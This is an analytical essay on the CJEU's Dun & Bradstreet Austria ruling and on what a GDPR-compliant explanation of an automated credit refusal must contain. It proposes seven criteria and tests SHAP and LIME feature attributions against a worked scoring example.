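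Much of a test depends on how the words "actually applied" are read. German was the language of the case, and the German text has *konkret angewandt*, which the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), quoted in a circular to the credit industry. *Konkret* suggests "in this particular instance", whereas the English "actually" suggests "in reality". A true general description of the lender's model would satisfy the English word but perhaps not the German one. It seems safest to require that the explanation be true and concern this person's decision.

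The Court of Justice noted that the duty in Article 12(1) to be concise, transparent and intelligible applies to everything a person can obtain under Article 15, including information about automated decisions. The Court relied more on the provision's purpose than on this context. According to paragraph 55, the person needs this information mainly to give their view of the decision and contest it, and paragraph 56 adds that they must be able to understand the reasons for the decision before they do so. An applicant who does not know that the missed payment affected the decision has no reason to show the lender that the credit bureau confused them with someone else.

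Under paragraph 59, a controller does not meet its duty by merely sending a complex mathematical formula or by describing every step of the automated process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Most people cannot read such a formula, even though it is short. Each line in a list of steps may be readable, but a model with thousands of parameters would need thousands of lines, and the person would still have to find the few that decided their case.

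This contradicts the expert, who had thought that CK could understand her profile only with the formula. Langenbucher and Bauer, two professors at Goethe University Frankfurt, regret it in *Explaining Credit Scores*. They argue that specialists could have turned the formula into something consumers can understand, or used it to audit the model and support lawsuits, and that the Court has taken this possibility away. That may overstate the ruling. The Court held that a formula alone is not enough. It did not forbid anyone to provide one, though it did not clearly entitle CK to it either.

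Under paragraph 61, a model's complexity also does not relieve the lender of its duty to explain. Together with paragraph 59, this puts pressure on lenders with large models. A lender with a more complicated model has to leave out more to keep the text short, and the short text can then more easily misdescribe what the model did.

Finally, the Court addressed the conflict between CK's good score and the refusal, without deciding whether D&B's information was false. If D&B had simply failed to give CK the profile it sent to the phone company, she could obtain that profile through her right of access. But if the "actual" profiling gave a different result from the "equal weighting" that D&B described to her, paragraph 65 requires D&B to explain the difference, and the procedure and principles behind the actual result. This is the best evidence in the judgment that an explanation must match what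 the system did.

### Seven criteria

The Court's answer in paragraph 66 is short, and most of the usable detail is in the reasoning before it. Some of the rest comes from the non-binding Opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that Advocate General Richard de la Tour gave the Court in September 2024. The Opinion went further than the Court later did on whether people must be able to verify what a controller tells them.

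In the table, "paragraphs" refers to the judgment and "points" to the Opinion. The criteria come from the sources, but the evidence and pass conditions are a proposal for putting those criteria into practice.

| Criterion | Source and authority | Evidence needed | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The procedure actually applied | Paragraphs 58, 65 and 66. Binding, as part of the Court's answer | The model version, cut-off, policy rules and logs from the day of the decision | Everything the lender states about the procedure is true of the system that made this decision |
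| 2. Which personal data the system used | Paragraph 61. The Court's reasoning | The logged inputs and their sources | The person can tell which of their data the system used, and the text names none that it did not use |
| 3. Why this result | Paragraphs 56 and 57. The Court's reasoning | The path from the person's data to the score, and from the score to the refusal | The stated reasons produced this result, and would not fit every applicant whatever their data |
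| 4. What variation in the data would have changed the result | Paragraph 62. Optional: a national court "could" find it sufficient | Reruns of the same system on changed inputs | Each change described leads to the result stated |
| 5. Concise and intelligible | Paragraphs 49, 59 and 66, and Article 12(1). Binding, as part of the Court's answer | The text itself and trials with readers | A reader without technical training can say why the lender refused |
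| 6. Usable for contesting | Paragraphs 55, 56 and 58. The Court's reasoning | A list of the objections open to this person, compared with the text | The person can name something specific to correct, dispute or add |
| 7. Checkable | Points 68, 71 and 96. Persuasive only; absent from the Court's answer | The model or formula, the logs and comparison cases | Someone independent of the lender can repeat the check and get the same result |

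Some of these criteria overlap. An explanation that gives the wrong reasons also misdescribes the procedure, so it fails both criterion 1 and criterion 3. The two are still worth separating, because an explanation can pass criterion 1 and fail criterion 3. For example, a system-level explanation of the lender's scoring can be entirely true without giving any reason why this applicant scored 32.

What an explanation must cover depends on who gives it. Langenbucher and Bauer point out that CK probably faced two automated decisions, D&B's calculation of the score and the phone company's use of a minimum score, and that only D&B's part was before the Court. A credit agency in D&B's position arguably has to explain only the score. The lender in the example both calculates the score and applies the cut-off, so it has to explain both steps.

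Criterion 2 concerns which data the lender used. The applicant may also want to check whether the data are correct, and in paragraph 63 the Court of Justice based that right on the opening sentence of Article 15(1), not on point (h). The applicant can therefore demand the payment record as well as the explanation, but a missing copy of the record does not by itself make the explanation inadequate.

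#### The "could" in paragraph 62

The Court's wording makes criterion 4 weaker than a requirement. The Vienna court "could, inter alia" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. That leaves national courts free to accept other kinds of explanation, and arguably to reject this one. Some readers have nonetheless treated the criterion as a requirement. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a consumer-law blog's note published within a week of the judgment, lists the effect of a variation in the data among the things a controller must explain.

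At an income of €3,600, the example model gives 40 + 36 − 10 − 4 − 12 = 50 points, just enough for approval. The lender could therefore write, "We would have approved your application if you had earned €3,600 a month." This sentence is true, short and easy to understand, but it leaves out the missed payment and the recent move. An applicant who knows only this sentence would not discover that the credit bureau had the wrong record. So the sentence meets criterion 4 but fails criterion 2, which, unlike criterion 4, is not qualified by "could". Finding such statements and choosing among the many true ones is a separate problem.

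Langenbucher and Bauer expect lenders to choose the examples that suit them. Only the company with the model can generate these examples, it has an interest in how they look, and neither the consumer nor an outside observer can easily tell when it has chosen selectively. They propose a neutral body that can look at the model and produce standardised explanations.

#### Consistency and a causal link

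The seventh criterion comes from the Opinion, where Richard de la Tour said the person must be able to ensure that there is "an objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and criteria used and the result. In point 68 he equated this with being able to check whether the information corresponds to the facts, and in point 69 he recalled that the information D&B gave apparently did not.

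Consistency and causation need different checks. Suppose the lender writes that the applicant began with 58 points, lost 20 for the missed payment and 6 for the move, and ended with 32. The applicant can confirm that the numbers add up, but not that the model took 20 points for the missed payment. On the most natural reading it did not, because removing the missed payment alone raises the score by 22. Someone has to change the input and run the model again to test for a causal link.

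The Court's answer does not contain the phrase, although the Vienna court had asked about verification directly. The judges may have rejected the idea, thought it unnecessary, or preferred to leave it to national courts. Richard de la Tour doubted that the Court could specify the information in as much detail as the Vienna court hoped. But the Court did hold that D&B must explain the actual profiling, and nobody can enforce that duty unless someone can find out what the profiling was. The practical case for criterion 7 is therefore strong, even though its legal authority is the weakest of the seven. It is unclear whether the person must be able to check the explanation, or whether it is enough that an authority or court can.

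### The narrow reading and the broad reading

The judgment can support two different tests. On a narrow reading, a lender passes if it tells the person in plain words which data it used and, perhaps, what would have changed the result. On a broad reading, the lender must also explain how the system used the data and how much each item mattered.

Several features of the text favour the narrow reading. The Court's question was about an "exhaustive" explanation, but its answer drops that word and refers to "relevant information". Paragraph 60 repeats regulators' old advice to find simple ways of giving the rationale or the criteria. Paragraph 61 requires that the person can understand which of their data the controller used, but does not mention how the controller used them. The Court of Justice's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used".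 The press office seems to have noticed the gap, but a press release is not binding. Langenbucher and Bauer also read the judgment narrowly. In their view, it does not entitle consumers to an account of how the controller computes the score, such as the weights, and the Court's suggested solution rests on statements about what would have changed the score.

The Austrian courts have been strict about when the right under Article 15(1)(h) applies. In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's highest administrative court, overturned a ruling against a credit agency. A mail-order company had looked up a man's score in 2019, and the lower court had found that such scores were generally a decisive factor in how the agency's clients treated their customers. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that the lower court should have established that there was a specific automated decision about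 this man and that it had a real effect on him, because a mere possibility does not trigger the right. This makes the right harder to use, particularly for people who don't know what a shop did with their score. But it hardly helps a lender that wants to give a minimal explanation, because if the right depends on a specific decision, it is natural to expect an explanation of that decision.

Those who favour the broad reading can cite "all relevant information" in paragraph 43 and the four or five senses of "meaningful" that the Court combined. They can add that a list of data does not describe a procedure. Someone who knows that the lender used their income, payment history and address still does not know how it used them. Richard de la Tour said explicitly that a controller should describe the method, the criteria and their weighting, although he did not think it had to disclose its algorithm.

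The Austrian authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, has taken this side. Twelve days after the judgment, it told the credit industry in its circular to expect a high standard. It said that a general description would probably not be enough and that the answer had to address the individual case. In line with paragraph 62 of the judgment, it said controllers could give information about variations.

A decision in September showed what the authority meant. A man's agent had applied online for an energy contract on his behalf. Within a minute the supplier sent an email welcoming him as a customer, then another refusing him because of his credit rating. The rating came from the agency KSV1870 Information. When he asked about it, the agency listed the variables that could enter his score and stated that each could have a positive, negative or neutral effect. The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) found this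 statement trivial, since no other kind of effect is conceivable. It saw as little value in being told that payment problems lower a rating and property raises it, since any layperson would guess this.

The reasoning is useful beyond that case, and the pass condition for criterion 3 draws on it. A statement that would be true of every applicant, whatever the model did with their data, cannot explain a result, so "Several factors influenced your score" fails.

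The authority gave KSV1870 four weeks to provide a proper answer and specified what it had to contain:

- the specific personal data used and the mathematical and statistical principles of the calculation;
- the importance of each input and how it influenced the result;
- the possible effects of the score on a contract;
- all of this in a form that an average person could understand and easily access.

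This is close to the Opinion and overlaps with criteria 1, 2, 3 and 5. The authority also criticised KSV1870 for not letting the man understand how far different data would have changed the result, but left that out of the four requirements. It seems to have treated such information as a good way to explain a score, but not a required one. The order does not deal with inputs whose importance depends on other inputs, such as the missed payment that lowers some applicants' scores by 10 points and others' by 22. It is also the decision of one national authority. The companies could appeal it to the Federal Administrative Court, and an appeal would normally suspend it.

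The broad reading is better on the question of "how". The Court's answer gives a right to an explanation of a procedure, which the narrow reading has to reduce to an inventory of data. The narrow reading is also hard to square with paragraph 65, which requires D&B to explain the difference between two ways of arriving at a score. It is less clear whether an explanation must include exact weights. The Court neither required nor excluded them, and an applicant can understand that a missed payment combined with a recent move was decisive without seeing the number 26. A lender that designs its test for the broad reading would pass under either, while one that designs for the narrow reading is relying on its own authority to disagree with the Austrian one.

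### No thresholds, and no verdict on methods

Even on the broad reading, the seven criteria are imprecise because the judgment, like the GDPR, sets no numerical thresholds. Suppose the lender's explanation tool estimates the joint effect of the missed payment and the move at 25 points, when it is really 26. Criterion 1 requires a true account of the procedure, but the judgment does not specify whether a one-point error matters. It also sets no maximum length for a "concise" explanation, and no share of readers who must understand the explanation for it to be intelligible.

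The lender has to choose these thresholds itself, before it sees the results, and be ready to justify them. It could require that no error in a stated effect be large enough to change the outcome or the order of the reasons. An error of one point would pass for this applicant, whose score is 18 points from the cut-off, but for someone with 49 points it could turn a refusal into an approval. Such a rule is easier to defend than a bare "95% accurate" because it has a reason that a judge could follow. The Court did not set this rule, though, and another lender could lawfully choose a different one.

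The other limit is that the criteria apply only to the explanation a person receives. The Court of Justice ruled on what D&B had to tell CK and did not discuss how a controller should find out what its own model did. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether feature attribution itself "complies with the GDPR", although it can help to show that an explanation is accurate. An engineer could write an adequate explanation of the example model by reading its formula. They will need an interpretability tool for a large model, but a controller can still send a misleading letter based on good output from that tool.

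### The notice and the evidence file

The criteria also conflict if a single document has to meet them all. The applicant needs a few plain sentences. Anyone who wants to check those sentences needs the model version, the logs and the reruns, but including these would make the text unreadable. The expert in Vienna tried to serve both purposes with one disclosure, which contained a formula, several tables and a list of at least 100 other people's scores. Under paragraph 59, sending the applicant only a formula, or a description of every step of the process, is not enough.

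The solution is to keep two documents. The notice is the text the lender gives the person. The evidence file is the technical record that supports the notice, which the lender keeps for an authority or court. Neither term comes from the judgment, but the division fits the law reasonably well. Article 58(1)(e) lets a supervisory authority obtain all the information it needs from a controller, whether or not an ordinary reader would understand it. Richard de la Tour also foresaw that the person might need more information to verify the accuracy of what they receive, and that this information could affect the rights of others. The Court ruled that a controller that wants to withhold protected information, such as trade secrets or other people's data, must submit it to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

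The expert's items divide fairly easily between the notice and the file. The applicant's own data belong in the notice, and so does the 12-month boundary, because it affects what they can do next. The formula and the comparison scores go in the file. The scores are other people's personal data, although Richard de la Tour suggested that anonymised examples could help a person understand their own result. The value given to each factor is a borderline case. A lender could put "18 points for income" in the notice, but most applicants wouldn't understand h = 1, so the lender would need to translate it into "the missed payment and the recent move counted more heavily together".

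Criteria 5 and 6 apply to the notice alone, and an assessor can judge them without seeing the model. Criterion 7 applies mainly to the file. For the others, the assessor has to compare the notice with the file, which is easiest if every factual sentence in the notice has an entry in the file. The sentence "your missed payment and recent move together lowered your score by 26 points" would have an entry recording the model version, the logged score of 32, the score of 58 from a rerun with both facts removed, and the difference. If the lender changes the sentence, it has to change the entry or make a new one.

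Either document can fail while the other is sound. KSV1870 may have had an excellent record of its calculations, but the man could not tell that from "positive, negative or neutral". D&B's problem was potentially worse, because "equal weighting" and a good score looked like an explanation. CK could suspect that something was wrong only because the phone company had refused her. If D&B had disclosed a poor score, it would have matched the refusal, and she would have had no visible reason to doubt the account of how D&B reached it. A false explanation that agrees with the result is the hardest kind for a person to detect, so the lender's evidence has to come from the model and not from how plausible the notice sounds.

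## Checking that feature attributions describe the procedure actually applied

An engineer who has to explain the score of 32 will probably start with a feature attribution. The usual tools are SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), and LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). The lender has to check whether the attributions meet criteria 1 to 3 (a true account of the procedure, the right data, and the reasons for this result).

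### How SHAP divides a score

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score.

The reference here is a person who earns €2,400, has not missed a payment and has a settled address. The example model gives this person 64 points, 32 more than the applicant. An engineer can get from the reference score to the applicant's by switching the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time. Switching income lowers the score by 6 points in any order. Because of the hidden unit, the missed payment lowers it by 10 points if switched before the recent move and by 22 if switched after. The move lowers it by 4 points if switched before the missed payment and by 16 if switched after. No order is more correct than another, so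 the Shapley value averages over all six, giving −6 for income, −16 for the missed payment and −10 for the address.

For a model with n inputs, the share of input i is

share of i = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

S is a group of other inputs that already have the applicant's values, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(S) is the resulting score. The exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i, and the second is the change in score from then adding i.

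Three inputs form only 8 groups, but 30 form more than a billion, so SHAP tools often use only a sample of groups for larger models.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing a model's output among its inputs has three properties. The shares add up to the output, an absent input gets a share of zero, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. Because exact shares always add up to the output, a correct total is not evidence that the explanation is good. The proof also doesn't specify a reference, so the engineer has to choose one.

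### The choice of reference

Here are the shares for the same applicant against three people who each earn €2,400.

| Reference person | Reference score | Income | Missed payment | Address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment, settled address | 64 | −6 | −16 | −10 |
| No missed payment, recent move | 60 | −6 | −22 | 0 |
| Missed payment, settled address | 54 | −6 | 0 | −16 |

The lender would approve all three people, so any of them is a plausible comparison for a refused applicant. Every number in the table is correct, but an applicant who saw only the second row would blame the missed payment, and one who saw only the third would blame the move. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reports the same effect in neural networks, where an input that is relevant under one reference can become irrelevant under another.

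The model can use a feature even when its share is zero. In the second row, the address has a share of zero because both people have recently moved, but with a settled address the applicant would have scored 48. If the lender left the address out of the notice because its share was zero, the notice would fail criterion 2.

In practice, SHAP usually compares the person with a sample of people and averages the results. Someone has to choose that sample, so the method is less neutral than it can look. Assume again that one applicant in ten has missed a payment, one in five has recently moved, and the average income is €2,400. The shares are then −6 for income, −15.5 for the missed payment and −8.5 for the address. If the lender instead draws its sample from a city where half of the applicants have recently moved, the shares become −6, −17.1 and −5.3. The address drops from second place to third,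 although neither the model nor the applicant has changed.

An engineer must also decide what it means for an input to be "absent". The most common version of SHAP replaces an absent input with values from the sample, regardless of the person's other data. Another version uses only values that typically occur with the data already known. *Null importance* (2026) points out that the meaning of a zero share depends entirely on this choice.

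The second version can also give a share to a feature the model does not use. Suppose the lender's files record one such feature, whether an applicant has a prepaid phone, and half of prepaid customers have missed a payment. Learning that an applicant has a prepaid phone then lowers the expected score by about 5 points (0.4 × 12.4), and this version attributes part of that drop to the phone. A notice that listed the phone as a reason would fail criterion 2.

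The lender therefore has to state and justify its reference, which the law does not supply. For a refusal, it seems reasonable to choose an approved person with none of the facts that count against the applicant, because a comparison with someone who shares one of those facts would hide its effect on the score. The lender should set the rule for choosing the reference before it sees any results and use it for everyone. A notice can include the reference in an ordinary sentence: "Someone with your income but no missed payment and no recent move would have scored 26 points more."

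### How LIME approximates a model

LIME fits a surrogate model to the area around one person. The tool makes many altered copies of the person's data, runs the original model on each, and gives copies that are closer to the person more weight. It then looks for the simple model g that makes this total as small as possible:

sum over all copies z of [ weight of z × (f(z) − g(z))² ] + penalty for complexity

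Here f is the original model and g is usually a short weighted sum. The weights in g become the explanation.

In the example model, the score rises in a straight line with income, so a surrogate can copy that part exactly. It cannot copy the hidden unit, because a weighted sum has no way to express "only if both". If LIME gives all four combinations of M and A equal weight, the best surrogate is

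g = 43 + income/100 − 16M − 10A

The surrogate gives the applicant 35 points, while the model gives 32. Its weights of −16 and −10 happen to equal the SHAP shares against the 64-point reference, but they no longer match if the engineer narrows the neighbourhood. If each changed fact cuts a copy's weight in the fit to a quarter, the surrogate's weights become −19.6 and −13.6. Its score for the applicant is then nearly right, at 32.5, but the two weights add up to a loss of 33.2 points, while the missed payment and the move together lower the model's score by 26. An applicant who read the weights as points lost would count part of the hidden unit's effect twice.

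SHAP and LIME are closely related. Lundberg and Lee showed that a regression like LIME's produces Shapley values with a particular choice of weights, and they used this result to build Kernel SHAP. LIME's usual settings do not produce Shapley values, which is why its surrogate's output can differ from the model's score for the applicant.

### When the tools disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-one had often seen explanation methods give conflicting results for the same prediction. They mostly meant that the methods gave different top inputs, put them in a different order, or differed on whether an input helped or hurt. Most did not count differences in the numbers themselves, since 24 of the 25 thought the numbers were not comparable between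 methods.

The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on four datasets. Two of these were German Credit, with 20 facts about each of 1,000 loan applicants, and COMPAS, with seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, perhaps because it has more inputs and so more ways for the methods to differ.

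In a separate study, 25 practitioners and researchers saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. They chose Kernel SHAP in about two thirds of the conflicts in which it appeared. A team that tells a compliance officer "we always use SHAP" may be following one of these arbitrary rules.

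*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports a milder version of the problem in credit risk. Across all applicants, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs, but their rankings of those eight were only weakly correlated (a rank correlation of 0.43, not statistically significant for eight inputs). LIME's top input, home ownership, ranked eleventh under SHAP. A lender that listed the top four factors could therefore send quite different notices depending on which tool it used.

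*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) objects to this line of research on the grounds that disagreement between two methods is evidence of a fault only if both are meant to calculate the same thing, with the same reference and the same way of altering the inputs. Most reported disagreements do not meet that condition. In the example, −16 and −22 are both right about the missed payment because they are answers to different questions. An engineer should first check that the methods explain the same output and use the same definition of an absent input. If they still differ, at least one has an error or too small a sample.

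The objection shows that the methods are much less at fault, but this does not help the applicant. The lender can still choose among several correct answers, and criterion 3 requires the reasons that produced this result.

### What the impossibility results rule out

Applicants who read that their income lowered their score by 6 points will naturally assume that a slightly higher income would have helped. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that SHAP does not generally support this kind of conclusion. Their theorem covers any method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference from the reference. Linearity requires that, when the model only adds up separate effects, each input's share depends only on that input's effect.

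They treated the reading of an attribution as a test. Someone sees the shares and has to decide between two claims about the model near this person, for example that raising the income would raise the score or that it would lower it. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the second claim when it is true, and specificity is the chance of keeping to the first when that is true. In the worst case over all the models that might have produced the shares,

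specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A person who ignored the shares and guessed could do equally well.

In the example, the −6 for income depends only on the model's scores at €1,800 and €2,400. A different model could match those two scores and still lower the score of someone whose income rises from €1,800 to €1,850. Income's share would still be −6, but the applicant's conclusion would be wrong.

The theorem applies only when the input can take many values, so it covers income but not a yes-or-no fact such as M. The model must also come from a family flexible enough to bend in this way, which includes neural networks of reasonable size but not linear models. For linear models, attributions recover the model's behaviour correctly.

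A worst case might be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval, and checked whether they could use attributions to work out which way to move an input and whether the model reacted to that input at all. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and simpler methods that use only the model's slope near the person's data sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not reliably.

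In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if the models that could still have made the prediction are less complex, as a group, than those possible without the explanation. By this definition, SHAP is informative about shallow decision trees but not about trees of unlimited size.

Suppose the applicant learns the score of 32, the reference score of 64 and the shares of −6, −16 and −10. These figures fit both the example model and a model with no hidden unit that always subtracts 16 points for a missed payment and 10 for a move. But the two models can decide differently for another applicant. Someone on €2,000 with a missed payment and a settled address gets 50 points and a loan from the example model, but 44 points and a refusal from the other.

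Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that such explanations, in their current form, could be appropriate under Article 86 of the AI Act. That seems too strong for the GDPR, because their result concerns a reader who has only the prediction and the explanation, whereas the lender has the model and an authority can demand access to it. The result still gives the lender a reason to supplement the shares. Günther and colleagues suggest disclosing how simple the model is, or showing that the explanation also holds for similar people. In the example, one sentence saying that the missed payment and the move counted more heavily together would rule out the model without a hidden unit.

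#### Correlated inputs and retraining

Lenders often have several inputs that carry nearly the same information, such as salary and bonus. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that no ranking of such inputs can be all three of faithful to the model, stable when the developers retrain it, and complete, meaning that it ranks every input. They verified the proof by computer. The three properties conflict because one training run may produce a model that relies mainly on salary and the next a model that relies mainly on bonus, with almost no difference in accuracy, so a ranking faithful to each model has to change.

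In a simulation with 10,000 loan applications and five related kinds of income, 25 models differed only in their random starting numbers. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason given for refusal depended on the model. But on 32,581 real loans from the American platform Lending Club, no pair of correlated inputs was unstable, because one input in each pair clearly mattered more.

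As a remedy, they propose averaging the attributions of at least 25 models, and call the result a defensible explanation for regulators. It would be hard to defend under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, because only one of those models was used to refuse the applicant. The average describes a procedure that the lender did not apply, so it fails criterion 1 unless the lender also decides by averaging the models. A faithful explanation may cite the applicant's salary even if the explanation for a retrained model would have cited their bonus. An applicant might reasonably find that arbitrary, but they would then be objecting to the decision rather than the explanation.

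### When the lender chooses the explanation

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that a lender and a refused applicant want different things. A lender that expects a complaint wants an explanation that is hard to contest, whereas an engineer debugging a model wants the most revealing one. The lender also controls the choice of method, the settings, the reference data and the model.

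Bordt and colleagues tested how attributions change with the attribution method, the reference sample and the model. Four attribution methods gave markedly different pictures of one model's prediction for one person. In a small constructed dataset with two groups of people, replacing a reference sample of one group with a sample of both moved almost the whole attribution from one input to the other. On a diabetes dataset, two types of model agreed on 94% of predictions, but their explanations could differ even where the predictions matched. A lender could choose among such explanations without falsifying anything. People can also deliberately make attribution tools give misleading results.

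They conclude that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so nobody can show that one reasonable attribution is more correct than another. An examiner with enough access to check the explanation should ignore it and test the model directly.

The advice to test the model is sound, and Bilodeau and colleagues reach a similar conclusion mathematically. They estimate that about 20,000 runs, a modest number for a credit model, would usually be enough to find out whether a model whose output changes at a limited rate reacts to small changes in ten inputs. Attributions can still help the lender explain its decision. The applicant cannot run the model but is entitled to an explanation, so someone at the lender has to decide which facts to mention. An attribution can suggest candidates among hundreds of inputs, which the lender can then confirm or reject by rerunning the model.

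Even when a decision has no single true reason, some statements about it are better than others. "Your address played no part" is false of the example model whichever reference is used. A lender that fixes the method, settings and reference in advance has much less freedom in choosing an explanation, though it can still choose a convenient rule at the start. An authority should therefore ask both what the lender chose and when.

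### Checks to run before relying on an attribution

To test the attributions, the engineer replaces an input with its reference value and runs the model again. For the applicant, removing the missed payment adds 22 points, removing the move adds 16, and raising the income to €2,400 adds 6. Their attributed shares are −16, −10 and −6, which is the same order, so the ranking passes. The first two effects are larger than their shares because of the hidden unit. Removing the missed payment and the move together adds 26, which matches their combined share.

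The attribution fails if removing a supposedly important input barely changes the score, or if removing an input with a small share changes it a lot. The shares against the recent mover fail in the second way if someone reads the zero for the address as "irrelevant", because settling the address adds 16 points. Some removals create unlikely people, such as a 19-year-old with 20 years of employment, and the model's score for them may mean little. Krishna and colleagues mention a variant that retrains the model without the input. This avoids some of these cases, but the retrained model is not the one used to refuse the applicant, so the variant gives weak evidence for criterion 1.

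To test whether the explanation depends on the model, the engineer replaces the model's trained parameters with arbitrary ones and runs the tool again. The explanation should change. Suppose the deductions for the missed payment and the move swap places, and the hidden unit now adds 3 points instead of taking off 12. Against the 64-point reference, the correct shares become −2.5 for the missed payment and −8.5 for the move. If the tool still reports about −16 and −10, its output reflects the data or the tool's own method rather than the model.

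The comparison has to be numerical because charts can be misleading. Bordt and colleagues found that, on a breast cancer dataset, SHAP explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same kind of model trained on random labels. Passing this check shows only that the tool's output depends on the model.

Ribeiro and colleagues noted that one can estimate and report how faithful a LIME explanation is. The engineer should do so on new altered copies of the applicant's data that the tool did not fit the surrogate to, and compare decisions as well as scores. The surrogate with equal weights is 3 points off for the applicant, which does not change the decision because the applicant is 18 points below the cut-off. For a similar applicant who earns €2,000, missed a payment and has a settled address, the surrogate gives 47 and the model gives 50, which turns an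 approval into a refusal. An average error can hide this if few of the copies are close to the cut-off. A large error, or a cluster of wrong decisions, means that the surrogate follows a different rule from the model for people like the applicant.

One check is to rerun the attribution method with different seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random choices. LIME draws its altered copies at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that this makes its explanations uncertain. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP across repeated runs. If the leading reasons change places between runs on the same model with the same settings, the attribution fails the check. A larger sample usually helps. Caraker and colleagues kept one neural network fixed and reran Kernel SHAP 20 times with different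 reference samples. The order was unstable for 11% of input pairs with samples of 50 people and 4% with samples of 200. When they retrained the network instead, 87% were unstable, so the engineer must keep the model fixed.

**Repeating with other references.** Attributions can change here without being wrong, as the three reference people showed. If the leading reason stays the same under every reasonable reference, the lender can state it with some confidence. If it changes, a notice that gives one reason without the comparison behind it fails criterion 3. The same applies to how the lender groups its data. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* studied the effect of sorting a continuous input into bands while the model stays fixed. In between 45% and 94% of cases, the SHAP values changed substantially but the predicted class did not, although the ranking of inputs hardly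 changed.

For most of these checks, the lender can use the pass mark suggested earlier, which allows no error that changes the outcome or the order of the reasons.

### Can an approximation describe what was "actually applied"?

An attribution that passes all the checks is still a simplification. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the full description of the model. The Court considered such a description too complex to count as an explanation on its own. If "actually applied" required perfect fidelity and "concise" ruled out a full description, no lender with a large model could comply.

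Metikoš (2025) argues in *A Procedural Sedative* that the Court avoided the problem by lowering the standard, so that people have a right to an explanation but "not a right to an accurate explanation". The controller produces and selects the explanation, and outsiders can hardly assess it without technical information. The concern about checking is justified, but the conclusion about accuracy seems to go too far, because D&B's duty under paragraph 65 to explain its actual profiling would make little sense if accuracy were optional.

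A better approach is to check whether each sentence in the notice is true, even if it leaves a lot out. "Your missed payment and your recent move were the main reasons for your low score" omits nearly everything about the calculation but is still true. It would remain true if sampling error had put the two factors' joint share at 25 points instead of 26.

"Your missed payment cost you 16 points" is harder to defend. The figure is a correct Shapley value, but it is an average of two calculations, and an applicant has no way of knowing that. The example model never subtracts 16 points for anything, and no rerun with only the missed payment removed produces that number. Under criterion 1, the lender should either explain the average or, more sensibly, keep the 16 in the evidence file and report the result of a rerun in the notice.

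A surrogate's rule is an even worse description of the procedure. "We deduct 16 points for a missed payment and 10 for a recent move" describes a system the lender does not have, even though it predicts many decisions correctly. A surrogate can help an engineer decide what to investigate, but the lender needs evidence from the original model to support a statement about the procedure.

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that a bank should justify a decision by giving the facts, the relevant rules, and an argument that connects them to the result, just as a judge justifies a ruling without describing which neurons fired. Most applicants would find this more useful than a list of weights. But a lender could write a sensible justification for refusing someone with a missed payment when its model had actually based the refusal on their address. The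 justification might show that the refusal was reasonable, but it would not explain the procedure actually applied, and applicants could use both kinds of information.

### Using a model that needs no approximation

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should avoid creating this problem instead of trying to solve it. For decisions that matter, they should use interpretable models, which people can follow directly. According to Metikoš, Rudin even objects to calling what tools produce from a black box an "explanation", and prefers "approximation".

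A lender could replace the example model's hidden unit with a short table that starts at 40 points, adds one for every €100 of income, and deducts 4 for a recent move, 10 for a missed payment, or 26 for both. Every applicant would get the same score as before, and the lender could read the reason for a refusal from the table without choosing a reference sample or running SHAP. An interpretable model can therefore include a combined effect, as long as someone writes it in explicitly.

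This is also harder than the example suggests. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 possible pairs, and a model that listed thousands of combined effects would be unreadable. The developers would have to leave most of them out, which might make the model less accurate.

Defenders of complex models think Rudin's proposal would mean losing accuracy. Lundberg and Lee wrote in 2017 that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets, and Krishna and colleagues said much the same of neural networks. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues in reply that it is unclear whether a high-stakes decision ever needs a black box, and that most people never try to build an interpretable model. If so, most people cannot know how much accuracy they would lose by using one.

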